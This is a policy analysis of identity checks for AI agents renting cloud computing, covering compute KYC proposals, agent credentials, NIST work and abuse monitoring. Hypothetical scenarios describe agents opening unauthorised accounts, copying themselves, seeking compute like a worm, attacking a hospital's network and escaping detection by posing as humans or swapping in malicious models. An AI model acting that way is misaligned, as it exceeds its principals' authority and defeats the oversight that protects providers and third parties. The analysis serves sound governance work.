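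The OCC followed in November with a framework for its examiners, which uses the term "super intelligence" for AI in general. Schroeder (2026) reported in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the document is not legally binding and that examiners should not treat the technology as a distinct risk. That position is close to the view that an agent is just another tool. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that a bank may classify its uses of AI by their potential consequences, by "transfer of agency" and by the degree of human oversight. Under that approach, how much a company has delegated matters even when the company's identity is known.

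All of this is about AI that banks themselves use. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on 7 December that regulators were looking at whether banks' policies on liability for AI agents were unfair. That inquiry is the closest thing to a position on customers' agents. Nothing in these documents changes who counts as a bank's customer, but this is weak support for the view, since regulators may not have considered the question yet. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to be more active on AI in finance than the federal agencies have been.

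### Egan and Heim's scheme for large AI developers

In October 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) made a detailed proposal for applying bank-style checks to computing for AI. American providers would identify the organizations that rent enough computing to train the most capable AI models. Microsoft had already called for something similar. The main aims were to stop foreign militaries from renting chips that they couldn't legally import, and to let the government know who was building potentially dangerous models.

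The checks would begin at a threshold of total computing, set at first to about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of projects. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computing.

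Providers could apply the threshold without looking at a customer's data. They already bill by the chip-hour and can convert those hours into a total number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the identity check would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because the few developers of the most capable models use far more computing than other customers. Providers would usually know about an order that large in advance, because the customer negotiates it with their sales staff.

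They wanted much more information than Commerce later proposed to require:

| | Bank identification rule | Commerce's 2024 proposal | 2023 scheme for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Those opening new bank accounts | Foreign customers of American cloud providers | Those near the computing threshold, foreign or American |
| People named in a company's file | None in most cases, though a separate rule covers beneficial owners | Beneficial owners | Directors, senior managers and beneficial owners |
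| Government identification numbers | Required | Not required | Required |
| Purpose of use | Not required | Not required | A high-level description |
| Deadline for verification | A reasonable time after opening | Before opening | Before the customer reaches the threshold |

Commerce's proposal might leave no names on file for the company with six equal shareholders. The list of directors in Egan and Heim's scheme would solve this problem, because the provider would record all six people as directors, whether or not they controlled anything in practice.

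The question about purpose gives the provider something to compare with later activity. If a customer said it would run a finished model but its use looked like training a new one, or it ordered far more computing than its project needed, the provider would have grounds to ask again. Egan and Heim conceded that the answers are hard to verify. Training a model and running one both take a lot of computing, and some providers sell "confidential" services that hide the customer's data even from them. The provider could still look at how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how they are connected.

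A stated purpose would have been useful in the hospital case, because running scheduling software for clinics doesn't involve attacking a hospital's network, whether a person or an AI agent is giving the commands. But a provider that compares a customer's stated purpose with its actual use is doing more than identifying the legal customer. The scheme that did most to bring entity-level checks into AI policy therefore included some monitoring.

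Egan and Heim also considered agents in a footnote. They imagined an AI model that behaved like a computer worm and sought out more computing, perhaps to copy itself. They proposed making sure that only "legitimate legal entities" could get access. But a model would need far less computing to run a few copies of itself than to train a new GPT-4, so it would stay well below their threshold. The footnote makes more sense alongside their recommendation to combine the scheme with the identity checks that President Trump had ordered in 2021. Every account would then get a light check, and the largest customers a thorough one.

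Commerce proposed something like this in January 2024, combining identity checks for all foreign customers with reports on the training of large models. The upper tier required reports but no deeper check of the customer, and neither tier has taken effect. The November 2026 export rule on remote access to advanced chips concerns a gap that Egan and Heim had pointed out, but it is an export control and does not replace a general identity check.

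### When the agent had no authority

This view is concerned with one of the four meanings of recognition, *tracing the owner*. Its supporters can say that the other three are the company's own business. The obvious objection is that an agent's action may not be attributable to the company. The E-SIGN Act makes attribution a condition but doesn't explain when it is met, and UETA largely leaves the matter to other law.

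The founders told their agent to stay with the existing provider, but it opened an account with a second one. Proskauer discusses a similar case, in which a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair for £250. Its reading of UETA suggests that the user would be bound by default and might then try to recover the money from the agent's developer. UETA's protection against mistakes mainly covers people. Someone who typed 400 servers instead of 40 into an automated form might be able to cancel if the form gave no chance to correct the number and the person acted promptly and hadn't benefited from the servers. If an agent made the same mistake, the parties would have to rely on their contract and the general law of mistake.

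Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, offers a fuller reply. A company that gives its purchasing manager a title and a budget usually can't escape a contract by revealing that it had privately told her not to sign, because its own conduct gave the seller good reason to think she had authority. The founders did much the same when they gave software a card and a company mailbox. If they learned about the second account and kept using it, they would probably have ratified the contract, which means adopting it after the fact. A program is not legally an agent in this sense, so courts would have to apply these doctrines by analogy, but the analogy is close.

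The view fails when nobody at the company gave the agent documents or authority. Suppose a stranger's agent found the founders' passport scans online and opened an account in the company's name. The company would not be bound by the agreement, because it did nothing to mislead the provider. A human who signs without authority can be personally liable to the other party, but an agent has no money and cannot be summoned to court. Investigators would have only the names of the two founders, who are innocent. A supporter of the view could fairly answer that this is ordinary identity theft, which human criminals also commit, and that the remedy is better verification.

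Exactly what authority the agent had may matter less to investigators than to the provider's billing department. If the agent did belong to the company, the founders are the right people to question even if the contract is void. They can explain what they told the agent to do, and they may be able to stop it. Identifying the legal customer is therefore largely enough for investigators, provided that the name on file is real and does not belong to a shell company.

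The argument about incentives is weaker than the argument about contracts. Liability changes the behavior of people who pay attention and have something to lose. If the founders have fallen out and left the agent running, the threat of a lawsuit won't make either of them read its messages. The proposed rule also covers foreign customers, and a judgment from an American court may have little effect on a small company abroad. In such cases, identifying the customer would help investigators after an attack but would do less to prevent one.

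*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that linking an AI's actions to a human principal is essential but insufficient. It calls this link "thin" identity and compares it to the checks that banks make. In the opening story, a man lets an agent speed up his home internet, and the agent starts seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been connecting through a defense contractor's. He was easy to find, but he hadn't known what the agents were doing and can't find out which of them was responsible. The paper concludes that the law must also influence the agents directly, by putting at risk the resources they need for their goals.

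A supporter could reply that making owners pay for every such accident would push them toward safer agents. That works only if buyers can tell which agents are safer, and the man in the story had no way to tell. This is a serious objection to relying on liability alone, but not a reason to stop identifying owners.

Arbel and colleagues propose a remedy that would leave the provider's customer file almost unchanged. They want a new kind of company, the "A-corp", run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans. An A-corp could make contracts and hold property, so a cloud provider could accept it as a customer and record its owners like any other company's. But an A-corp would act only through a digital certificate, and its managing AI could pass limited permissions on to others, so the provider could also check whether the software making each request was entitled to act for the company.

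## The view that agents should be identified together with their owners

A provider could check an ordinary company's software in much the same way, without any change in company law. Suppose the two founders in Singapore sign a digital statement that lets their purchasing agent open one account with the American provider and spend up to $5,000 a month. If the provider checks this statement along with the company's papers, it will have a record of the company, the agent and the agent's authority to act for the company. This approach, known as Know Your Agent (KYA), supplements know-your-customer checks.

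The main argument for KYA is that it could prevent some problems that a customer check only helps to sort out later. For example, the agent opened an account with a second provider against the founders' instructions. If that provider had required proof of authority, the application would have failed, because the agent's only signed statement named the first provider. The same requirement would stop a stranger's agent that had found the founders' passport scans online, because it could not produce the signature without a secret key that stays with the company.

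KYA would also help investigators. If each of the company's agents had its own credential, the provider's records would show which agent had started the servers that attacked the hospital, and whether the founders had allowed it to buy servers. For this reason, NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, linked to whoever operates it.

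Gong makes a similar argument about finance. An agent may depend on an AI model, a data supplier and several other agents, so the other party needs to know whether each important step stayed within the principal's instructions, not just that somebody approved the account.

Loosemore's *Know Your Agent* (2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, gives the most practical account of KYA. For every consequential request, the service checks the signature of whoever runs the agent, then checks that the principal's permission is still valid and covers this exact action. The service also applies its own limits, such as a spending cap, and afterwards sends the principal a receipt. Loosemore focuses mainly on agents that act for individual consumers, but thinks much of this also applies between businesses.

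### What an agent credential contains

An agent credential relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has changed the text since it was signed.

The Singapore company is the natural issuer, because only the company can decide what its agent may spend. But the provider also has to know that the public key belongs to the company, because otherwise a valid signature would prove only that some unknown party had signed. A founder could register the key during the customer check, or a bank or identity service that already knows the company could confirm that the key is the company's.

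For this account, the credential might contain the following:

| Item | Entry | Use to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The company's name and registration number | Links the agent to the customer file |
| Operator | The company, or a software firm that runs the agent for it | Shows whom to contact about a fault |
| Agent | An identifier and the agent's own public key | Separates this agent from the company's others |
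| Software | Versions of the agent program and AI model | Shows what the company approved |
| Permitted actions | Open one account with this provider; start and stop servers | Rules out everything else |
| Spending limit | $5,000 per calendar month | Sets a cap on the account |
| Sub-agents | Allowed, within the same limit | Shows whether the agent may delegate |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 | Ends the authority unless the company renews it |
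| Withdrawal | A web address | Shows whether the company has cancelled the credential |

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl 2026) gives a real example of the format, from the Zurich firm MolTrust. The credential lets a shopping agent place orders with a store but not access the store's administrative pages. The agent may act only between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Zurich time, at most 20 times an hour, and may not delegate. The credential also caps the value of each transaction and expires after three months.

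### Opening an account with a $5,000 limit

With the credential in hand, the agent could open the account in five steps:

1. The agent fills in the sign-up form and attaches the credential.
2. The provider sends back a random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. This shows that the agent holds the key and hasn't just copied somebody else's credential.
3. The provider checks the company's signature on the credential, the expiry date and the withdrawal address.
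4. The provider compares the request with the permitted actions and completes its usual checks on the company.
5. The provider opens the account, records the agent's identifier and sets the monthly cap.

If a server costs 20 cents an hour, forty of them cost $192 a day and reach the $5,000 cap early on the 27th day. The provider could refuse the last six servers at the start, since 34 would fit within the cap for a 30-day month, or it could let all forty run and then cut them off, which might leave clinics without their schedules. The credential doesn't specify which to do, so the provider should warn a founder well before spending reaches the cap.

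A credential also can't track how much the agent has spent. If it were valid at any provider, the agent could open accounts with three of them and spend $15,000 a month, while each provider saw spending within the limit. Naming a single provider in the credential prevents this. NIST recommends such restrictions in general and considers the tools for them already available.

### Passing authority on and taking it back

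The purchasing agent can delegate testing to a second agent by signing a narrower credential, which might let the second agent start and stop test servers for one week and spend up to $500. The provider then checks the company's signature on the first credential and the purchasing agent's signature on the second. It also confirms that the second credential grants nothing that the first does not, since delegation in MolTrust's system can only narrow an agent's authority.

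Narrowing each credential isn't quite enough, because eleven sub-agents with $500 each could together spend $5,500. The provider also has to count all their spending against the original limit and keep a record of the chain of delegation. Without that record, investigators who find a testing agent won't know who appointed it.

The company can withdraw authority by marking the credential as cancelled at the withdrawal address, provided that the provider checks that address before each important action and not only at sign-up. The address may sometimes be unreachable, which MolTrust's system treats as a reason to refuse. A cloud provider might refuse new purchases but still allow repairs to existing servers, so that a fault at the issuer does not take down the clinics' software.

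Cancelling the credential would not by itself shut off the agent. During its first three weeks the agent may have created ordinary access keys inside the account, and these would still work. As NIST points out, a fixed key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who has it can use it. The provider would therefore need to record which keys came from which credential and cancel them together. The servers would also keep running until somebody stopped them.

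Expiring credentials could help with the hardest kind of recognition, *noticing lost direction*. If the founders fell out and both stopped reading the agent's messages, nobody would cancel its credential, but it would expire on 31 March unless someone renewed it, and the agent would lose its authority to buy. This works only if a person must deliberately renew the credential. A company that found this tedious could have software do it every quarter, and the provider would still see a valid signature each time.

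### Four designs

The first design extends the standards that already handle logins. OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, and OpenID Connect adds a signed statement of who the user is. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South and colleagues proposed extending both with credentials for agents, so that a service could see the user, the agent and the delegation between them. The OpenID Foundation, the nonprofit standards body behind OpenID Connect, has a community group working on identity for AI. The group's threat-modeling members contributed the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026).

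This design would be the easiest for cloud providers to adopt, because the standards are widely used. It fits an agent that works inside an existing account better than one that opens a new account, since a user normally logs in first and then grants access. When the Singapore agent tries to open an account with a new provider, the company has no login there to delegate from. The company's own login system, or another party the provider trusts, would have to vouch for the agent.

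*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a second design, which would give an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, and let others look up information about it. Arbel and colleagues place this among the approaches that could link an AI's actions to a human but would not separate one AI agent from another. The identifiers would make a cloud provider's access log more precise, but the provider would still need a statement of authority from the company.

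Decentralized identifiers, the third design, have no central issuer. The agent's owner generates a key pair and lists the public key in a shared registry, usually a blockchain, where anyone can look it up. Other parties then sign credentials about the agent. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a live check in which the agent must give evidence of its current condition, such as its workload, before another agent deals with it. On a test version of the Ethereum blockchain, the process took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees, which would be fast and cheap enough for opening an account. However, the security analysis assumes that the owner and the issuer behave correctly, and a dishonest owner is one of a cloud provider's main worries. The live check also doesn't show whether any person is following the agent's work.

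MolTrust has had a system of this kind running since March 2026. Kroehl, who works for the firm, says the system operates in eight sectors. Anyone can check its signatures independently, but one organization still runs the main registry.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defends decentralized identifiers on the grounds that people can copy and retire agents at machine speed, on platforms that don't trust each other and share no registrar. This is a good reason in an open market of agents but a weaker one for cloud accounts, because the provider already keeps a register of its customers and has to verify the company anyway.

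The A-corp is the fourth design and the only one that would need new legislation. An A-corp would act only through its digital certificate, which would give the provider a very clear test at sign-up. But the A-corp could also disown anything its software did without the certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough and also discuss legal mandates. The A-corp is a legal theory and has no trial results to compare with AgentDID's.

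For the Singapore company's account, login standards look like the best starting point, with a portable credential for the first contact with a new provider, but the choice isn't settled. SpruceID, which builds digital identity software, urged NIST to run a demonstration comparing OAuth with credential-based methods on security, overhead and ability to handle many agents.

### What counts as one agent

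All four designs require some idea of what counts as a single agent. A person has one body and usually one passport, but a purchasing agent can start seventeen copies of itself in a morning, and its developer may replace the AI model it runs on next month. In the story by Arbel and colleagues about the home internet connection, it isn't clear whether the original agent and its copies are one actor or eighteen, or whether the other companies' models that worked with them count too.

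Updates also create a security problem. Ramil and colleagues warn that somebody could register an agent properly, build a good reputation for it and then secretly swap in a malicious model. The identifier and its key would still work. Some existing tools can confirm which program is running on which machine, but not which AI model the program uses.

One response is to tie identity closely to the software. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived identity that is linked to verifiable facts, such as the signature of the agent's current code and model, and checked again at every critical operation. A swapped model would then fail the check, but so would a routine update until somebody approved it. If the model changed every two weeks, the founders would have to sign 26 approvals a year, and they would probably stop reading them. And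 if another company hosts the model, the founders may not know which version they are using.

Arbel and colleagues would rely on economic competition to determine which AIs are grouped together. The AIs that run an A-corp need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would lose their resources and disappear, and each survivor would behave like a single agent with stable goals. This prediction depends on competition having enough time to eliminate the others. An A-corp could attack a hospital long before it went bankrupt, and one backed by a hostile government might never go bankrupt.

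It is enough for a cloud provider to count grants of authority. If seventeen copies work under one credential, they share one $5,000 limit, and each has its own key so that their actions can be told apart in the log. Model updates are recorded but require new approval only if the company wants to give the agent more authority. The provider could then handle billing and tell investigators which copy sent a command without deciding whether the copies are the same agent.

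This approach works less well for keeping an agent out. If the provider banned a badly behaved agent, the company that owns it could give the same software a new key and apply again. The ban would have to cover the company, so the provider would again rely on the customer check.

### Agents that don't declare themselves

The main objection to KYA is that many agents will present no credential. The Singapore agent could use a founder's browser and password and look to the provider like an ordinary logged-in customer. NIST accepts that businesses may struggle to tell an agent from a human in this situation, at least where consumers are concerned. The objection is serious because owners with something to hide have less reason than others to declare their agents.

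Loosemore advises organizations not to depend on detecting agents from their behavior, though some providers might try it. A valid login shows control of an account, but it doesn't show that a human performed the action. Loosemore would instead require anyone taking a consequential action to present a credential that covers it or get fresh approval from a person.

For a cloud account, the consequential actions might be opening it, raising the spending limit, creating a sub-account and renting a large number of processors at once. Restarting a server would not count. The request for approval has to reach the person through a channel the agent doesn't control. A code sent to the company mailbox would go straight to the agent. A fingerprint prompt on a founder's own phone would be better, as would a call to a number the provider had found independently.

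This arrangement would also give honest companies a reason to declare their agents. The Singapore agent would otherwise need a founder's approval for each consequential action, but with a credential it could buy servers all month without interrupting anyone, as long as it spent less than $5,000.

Too many requests for approval would defeat the purpose, because people who see constant requests from an agent learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares the problem to attackers sending a user login prompts until the user gives in. If the provider asked about every server, the founders would get forty prompts on the first day. If it asked only about opening the account and raising the limit, they might get one or two in the first month and would be more likely to notice a problem.

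Even so, the arrangement limits undeclared agents without revealing them. An agent that stayed below every threshold could run the account for years while the provider assumed it was an engineer. A hostile owner would approve whatever the agent asked for. The approvals would be more useful against an agent that people were no longer directing, because nobody would answer when it tried to expand.

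A declared agent can still do harm. Reyzelman (2026) argues in *Intent, Not Identity* that the web's new identity layer for agents will show who is requesting access but not whether to grant it. That is a fair criticism of identity alone. A statement of authority helps somewhat more, since it can rule out purchases the company never wanted. But the credential in this example lets the agent start servers, and a server for scheduling appointments needs the same permission as one for attacking a hospital.

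### NIST's work by late 2026

NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so it would be the obvious source of a technical standard if Commerce wanted to add agents to its cloud rule. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The announcement lists three aims: leadership in international standards bodies, open-source protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. None of these aims mentions cloud accounts. NIST also promised guidelines and other results in the following months, and listening sessions on barriers to adoption starting in April.

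More specific work comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercially available products. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible project on agent identity in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle actions "on behalf of" somebody else, and how to issue and withdraw an agent's keys. These are the right questions for a cloud account, but the project would begin with agents inside an organization and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. External agents are the most relevant case here, because the Singapore company's agent is external to an American cloud provider.

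The three suggested uses are office work, security analysis, and developing and deploying software. None of them involves opening a cloud account. The last comes closest, because an agent deploying software may well start servers, though presumably in an account the organization already has.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session on 10 November, reported over 600 formal responses and still called the project "planned". By then NIST had published two blog posts on the subject, the second of which was *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on 27 October. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), also offered a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. No draft project description had appeared, so the project was still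 some way from its intended final product, a practice guide that organizations could follow.

The government has a similar gap. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported in August that, according to the intelligence official Doug Cossa, the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across its agencies.

NIST has not finished a standard for agent credentials, so Commerce could not cite one if it finalized its cloud rule now. Commerce could cite NIST's general digital identity guidelines, as it suggested in 2024, and the NCCoE intends to apply the latest version of those guidelines to agents. In the meantime, a rule could require certain facts about an agent and let each provider decide what proof to accept.

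### What an identification program would have to add

The proposed section 7.302 already covers the principal. To cover the agent as well, Commerce could add three requirements to the customer identification program. In plain words, they might read:

1. Before opening an account, the provider must ask who or what will administer it. If an AI agent will, the customer must identify the agent, the organization that runs it, its spending limit and the date on which its authority ends.
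2. The customer must name a person who can change the agent's instructions and stop it. The provider must speak to that person before opening the account and at least once a year afterwards.
3. The customer must notify the provider within ten business days if an agent takes over the account from a person, if a different agent or organization takes over, if the spending limit rises, or if the named person leaves. Routine software updates do not require notice.

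The first requirement, a declared operator field, would flag the agent if the customer answered honestly. Dishonest customers would leave it blank, but a provider that later found an agent could close the account over the false answer without first proving that the agent had done any harm. A credential could fill in the field automatically, or a small company could type the answers.

Commerce would have to decide which software counts as an agent. A program that picks the cloud provider probably should count, while a scaling program that adds a server at 70 percent load probably shouldn't. Providers could avoid most arguments over the definition by asking customers whether any software will decide what to buy, rather than just follow fixed instructions, without a person approving each purchase.

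The named contact matters more than the operator field because it doesn't depend on the customer admitting that an agent runs the account. Commerce should therefore require one for every account under the rule. The provider would have to speak to the contact directly, since an agent could answer an email and might manage a telephone call. A short video call would be harder to fake, though not impossible. For a large company, the contact could be a staffed operations desk, as long as the people there could stop the agent.

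A five-minute conversation would add a quarter to the twenty minutes that Commerce allowed for the existing steps, and arranging it would take more time. A firm that rents out servers for a few dollars a month could spend more on the conversation than it earns from the customer. A reasonable compromise would be to postpone the conversation until the customer's spending passed a modest threshold.

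The requirement to report changes is the weakest of the three, because it relies on somebody at the company remembering. If the founders had fallen out, neither would send a notice. The provider would eventually discover this at the yearly conversation, when it found nobody willing to take responsibility. The rule should also say what the provider should do then. Stopping every server at once could harm the clinics, so the provider might block new purchases, keep the existing servers running for thirty days and try to reach the company's other owners.

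## The view that providers should watch conduct rather than check identity

Many critics of the 2024 proposal wanted providers to look for signs of abuse in every account instead of checking every customer's identity. Activity on the Singapore agent's servers might show whether they are being used to schedule appointments or to attack a hospital, which a credential wouldn't show.

Watching conduct avoids some of the difficulties with agents. A provider that looks for attacks doesn't have to know who or what sent the commands, because a flood of traffic aimed at a hospital looks much the same whether a person, a script or an agent started it.

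In its 2024 *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, asked the government to scrap the identity checks and make it easier for companies and agencies to share information about threats. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade association, wanted Commerce to withdraw the rule and encourage best practices against abuse. It quoted a 2021 filing by another trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, on automated systems that compare an account's activity with its past behavior. It also cited Microsoft's 2021 description of its own measures.

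### Objections to universal identity checks

Critics mainly object that identity checks wouldn't stop the people they are meant to stop. ITIF expected attackers to use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that someone else had already verified. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition added that attackers can break into a legitimate customer's servers, in which case the provider's records would correctly identify the customer but not the attacker.

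Both filings rely on a September 2023 report in which a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications security found that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" foreign abuse of American infrastructure. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds because the committee had not been briefed on any rigorous studies of the alternatives and was relying on its own judgment. It was also assessing checks that included national identification information, and Commerce later left out national identification numbers.

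One of ITIF's examples counts against monitoring too. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, used valid accounts to get into American infrastructure networks and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. An identity check might not have stopped the group, but the people monitoring those networks also failed to notice it for years.

ITIF, like BSA, warned that identity records would attract hackers. The coalition was concerned about people living under repressive governments, who may rely on American services because those services don't require their names. Most of these people are foreign, so the rule would apply to them in full.

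ITIF also argued that the Electronic Communications Privacy Act forbids providers from handing customer records to the government without a warrant, the user's consent or another exception. That objection is stronger against the reports on AI training, which would name the customer, than against the ordinary identity file, which would stay with the provider until investigators made a lawful request. Trump revoked the order behind the training reports.

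Monitoring also intrudes on customers' privacy, and the critics were not entirely consistent about this. ITIF wanted providers to get better at detecting threats, but it also wrote that how customers use their services is none of the providers' business. The coalition praised providers' monitoring but also said that providers cannot see what customers run. The two positions are consistent only if providers can detect abuse without reading customers' files or programs.

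The critics also predicted lost business, since foreign customers who disliked the checks could rent from a provider outside the United States.

### What identity checks would cost

The U.S. Department of Commerce estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 providers and cost them between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year in total. The range is wide mainly because Commerce didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. For the upper limit, it added 1,812 telecommunications resellers to a core group of 25 providers, while accepting that most of those resellers probably don't sell cloud computing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition pointed to a census category that fits the industry better and contains over 17,000 firms.

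Commerce assumed that each provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, with each check taking an employee twenty minutes and costing about $39. Its low estimate implies only 2,000 checks a year across the industry, which is implausible for a market that includes Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

Suppose agents opened 10,000 accounts for foreign companies that the provider had never dealt with. At twenty minutes each, the checks would take about 3,333 hours. That is a year's work for one or two employees and would cost about $390,000. The cost would be much lower if one company's agent opened all 10,000, because the provider could verify the company once and reuse the result.

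The coalition thought twenty minutes was far too low. It cited a 2022 survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, which would come to between $5 million and $45 million for the 10,000 accounts. But banks are a poor comparison because they also have to look into where a customer's money comes from, and Commerce didn't propose anything like that for cloud customers.

If software automatically cleared 90 percent of the applications and the remaining 1,000 took an employee an hour each, the provider would need 1,000 hours instead of 3,333. But it would first have to buy or build the software. One of the coalition's members estimated that setting up an identification program could take a smaller company at least a year of engineering work and cost more than $1 million. For such a company, the cost of setup could matter more than the cost of each check.

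### The exemption for monitoring programs

The proposal already contains a version of what the critics wanted. Under section 7.306, the U.S. Department of Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification program if the provider ran a good enough abuse deterrence program. The provider would have to do five things:

1. Identify the Red Flags that matter for its accounts. A Red Flag is a pattern, practice or specific activity that points to possible malicious cyber activity.
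2. Detect those Red Flags, where appropriate with methods that protect customers' privacy.
3. Respond to them. The provider might watch the account more closely, contact the customer, change passwords, suspend the account or call the police. It might also decide that no response is needed.
4. Update the program as attackers' methods and its own services change.
5. Put senior people in charge. The board or a senior manager must approve the program and stay involved, and the provider must train staff and oversee its resellers.

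The provider would then send Commerce a written description of the program. The Secretary of Commerce would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would consider whether the program suited the provider's size and services, how well it dealt with Red Flags, and whether the provider oversaw its resellers effectively. Cooperating with law enforcement and joining an industry group that shares threat data would both count in the provider's favor.

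An exempt provider would still have to keep the program current, report significant changes and send Commerce a notice every year. The reports on AI training and the penalties for violations would also still apply. The draft is unclear about inspections, because one paragraph lists them among the duties that an exemption removes and another omits them from that list. Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time.

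The Internet Infrastructure Coalition welcomed the idea but doubted that providers would use it. The draft sets no deadline for a decision, no standard for revoking an exemption and no right of appeal, so a provider could spend heavily on a program and get nothing for it. The draft also lists suspicious identity evidence as a category of Red Flag, and the coalition took this to mean that exempt providers would still have to collect identity evidence. That reading is probably too strict, since the draft gives the category only as an example. ITIF thought that Commerce should instead exempt every provider with good security and impose the extra duties only on those that do too little.

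If Commerce went ahead anyway, the coalition wanted it to drop the identity checks for cheap services sold to individuals and small businesses. These are the easiest accounts for an agent to open, because the provider's staff never speak to the customer. For other services, the coalition wanted providers to be allowed to treat anyone who signs up from an American internet address as American. The Singapore company would then avoid the checks if its agent ran on a server in Oregon.

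### Red Flags that an agent would raise

Running an account with an agent is not a Red Flag in itself, since there is nothing malicious about it, though here too a provider could give sign-up by software a closer look. It might also notice several other things about the Singapore company's account:

| What the provider notices | Why the agent might cause it | Who else might cause it |
|---|---|---|
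| Forty servers within minutes of sign-up | It has a deployment plan | An engineer with an installation script |
| Commands at all hours from a data center's address | It runs there and doesn't sleep | A nightly backup program |
| A burst of new keys and sub-accounts | It separates testing from customer data | A large company setting up its departments |
| A sudden change in spending or type of server | It has found a cheaper arrangement | A company launching a product |
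| A run of refused commands | It tries things until one works | A script whose permissions have expired |
| Heavy traffic to a hospital that isn't a customer | It is attacking, or has made a serious mistake | A security firm that the hospital hired to test its defenses |

Ordinary automation produces the first five signs every day. A provider that suspended accounts for showing them would cut off many harmless customers and would miss an agent that worked slowly. The traffic to the hospital is much better evidence of an attack, but it would be just as suspicious if a person had sent it. Red Flags are therefore more useful for finding attacks than for finding agents. That is enough for the critics, who want to stop attacks regardless of who runs the account.

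Even when a provider looks only for attacks, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts and attackers are using 100 of them. A detector that caught 95 percent of those 100 accounts and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would produce 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. Staff would have to review about 54 accounts for each attacker they found.

ITIF acknowledged that attackers take care to look like ordinary customers, so providers have to judge by probabilities and will sometimes be wrong. It also acknowledged that the law gives providers little protection if they cut off a legitimate customer by mistake.

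### What a provider can see without reading customer data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, describe what providers can learn about a customer from the outside, drawing on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers, large and small.

| Information | Examples | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, card, internet addresses, times of access | Often |
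| Billing records | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of a group of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Partly, usually at the cost of slower work |
| Measurements of a single machine | How busy its processors and memory are | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | Programs and data | Providers typically can't inspect it |

The billing records are the most reliable, because the customer has to tell the provider what it wants to rent. They would show at once if the Singapore company went from forty servers to four thousand, but not why it did so.

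Providers can also see the commands that a customer sends to manage its account. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates break-ins using logs of these commands from Amazon's cloud. The system uses the identity and type of key behind each command, the source address, the time and any error code. These logs are the closest thing a provider has to a record of the agent's behavior, but they don't include the agent's instructions.

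Providers can learn a lot from traffic patterns. ITIF describes how, in 2022, Google Cloud blocked an attack of 46 million requests a second, then the largest of its kind on record, partly because it noticed sudden spikes in traffic from four countries at once. Google was protecting a customer from outsiders. Catching a customer who attacks somebody else is harder if the attack is small, or if the customer spreads it across several providers so that each sees only a part.

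Some of the methods that Heim and colleagues discuss can classify the work on rented machines without reading it. In one experiment, software used measurements from the machines to tell ten AI model designs apart with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centers are more varied than the experiment, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if the provider reports its suspicions to a regulator.

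However, these methods would do little to reveal an account run by an agent. They are meant to detect AI models being trained or run on the rented machines, and Heim and colleagues were mostly interested in the largest models. The Singapore company's forty servers run scheduling software. The AI model that manages them can run at another company, so the provider would find no AI on its own machines.

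### Tests of telling agents from people and scripts

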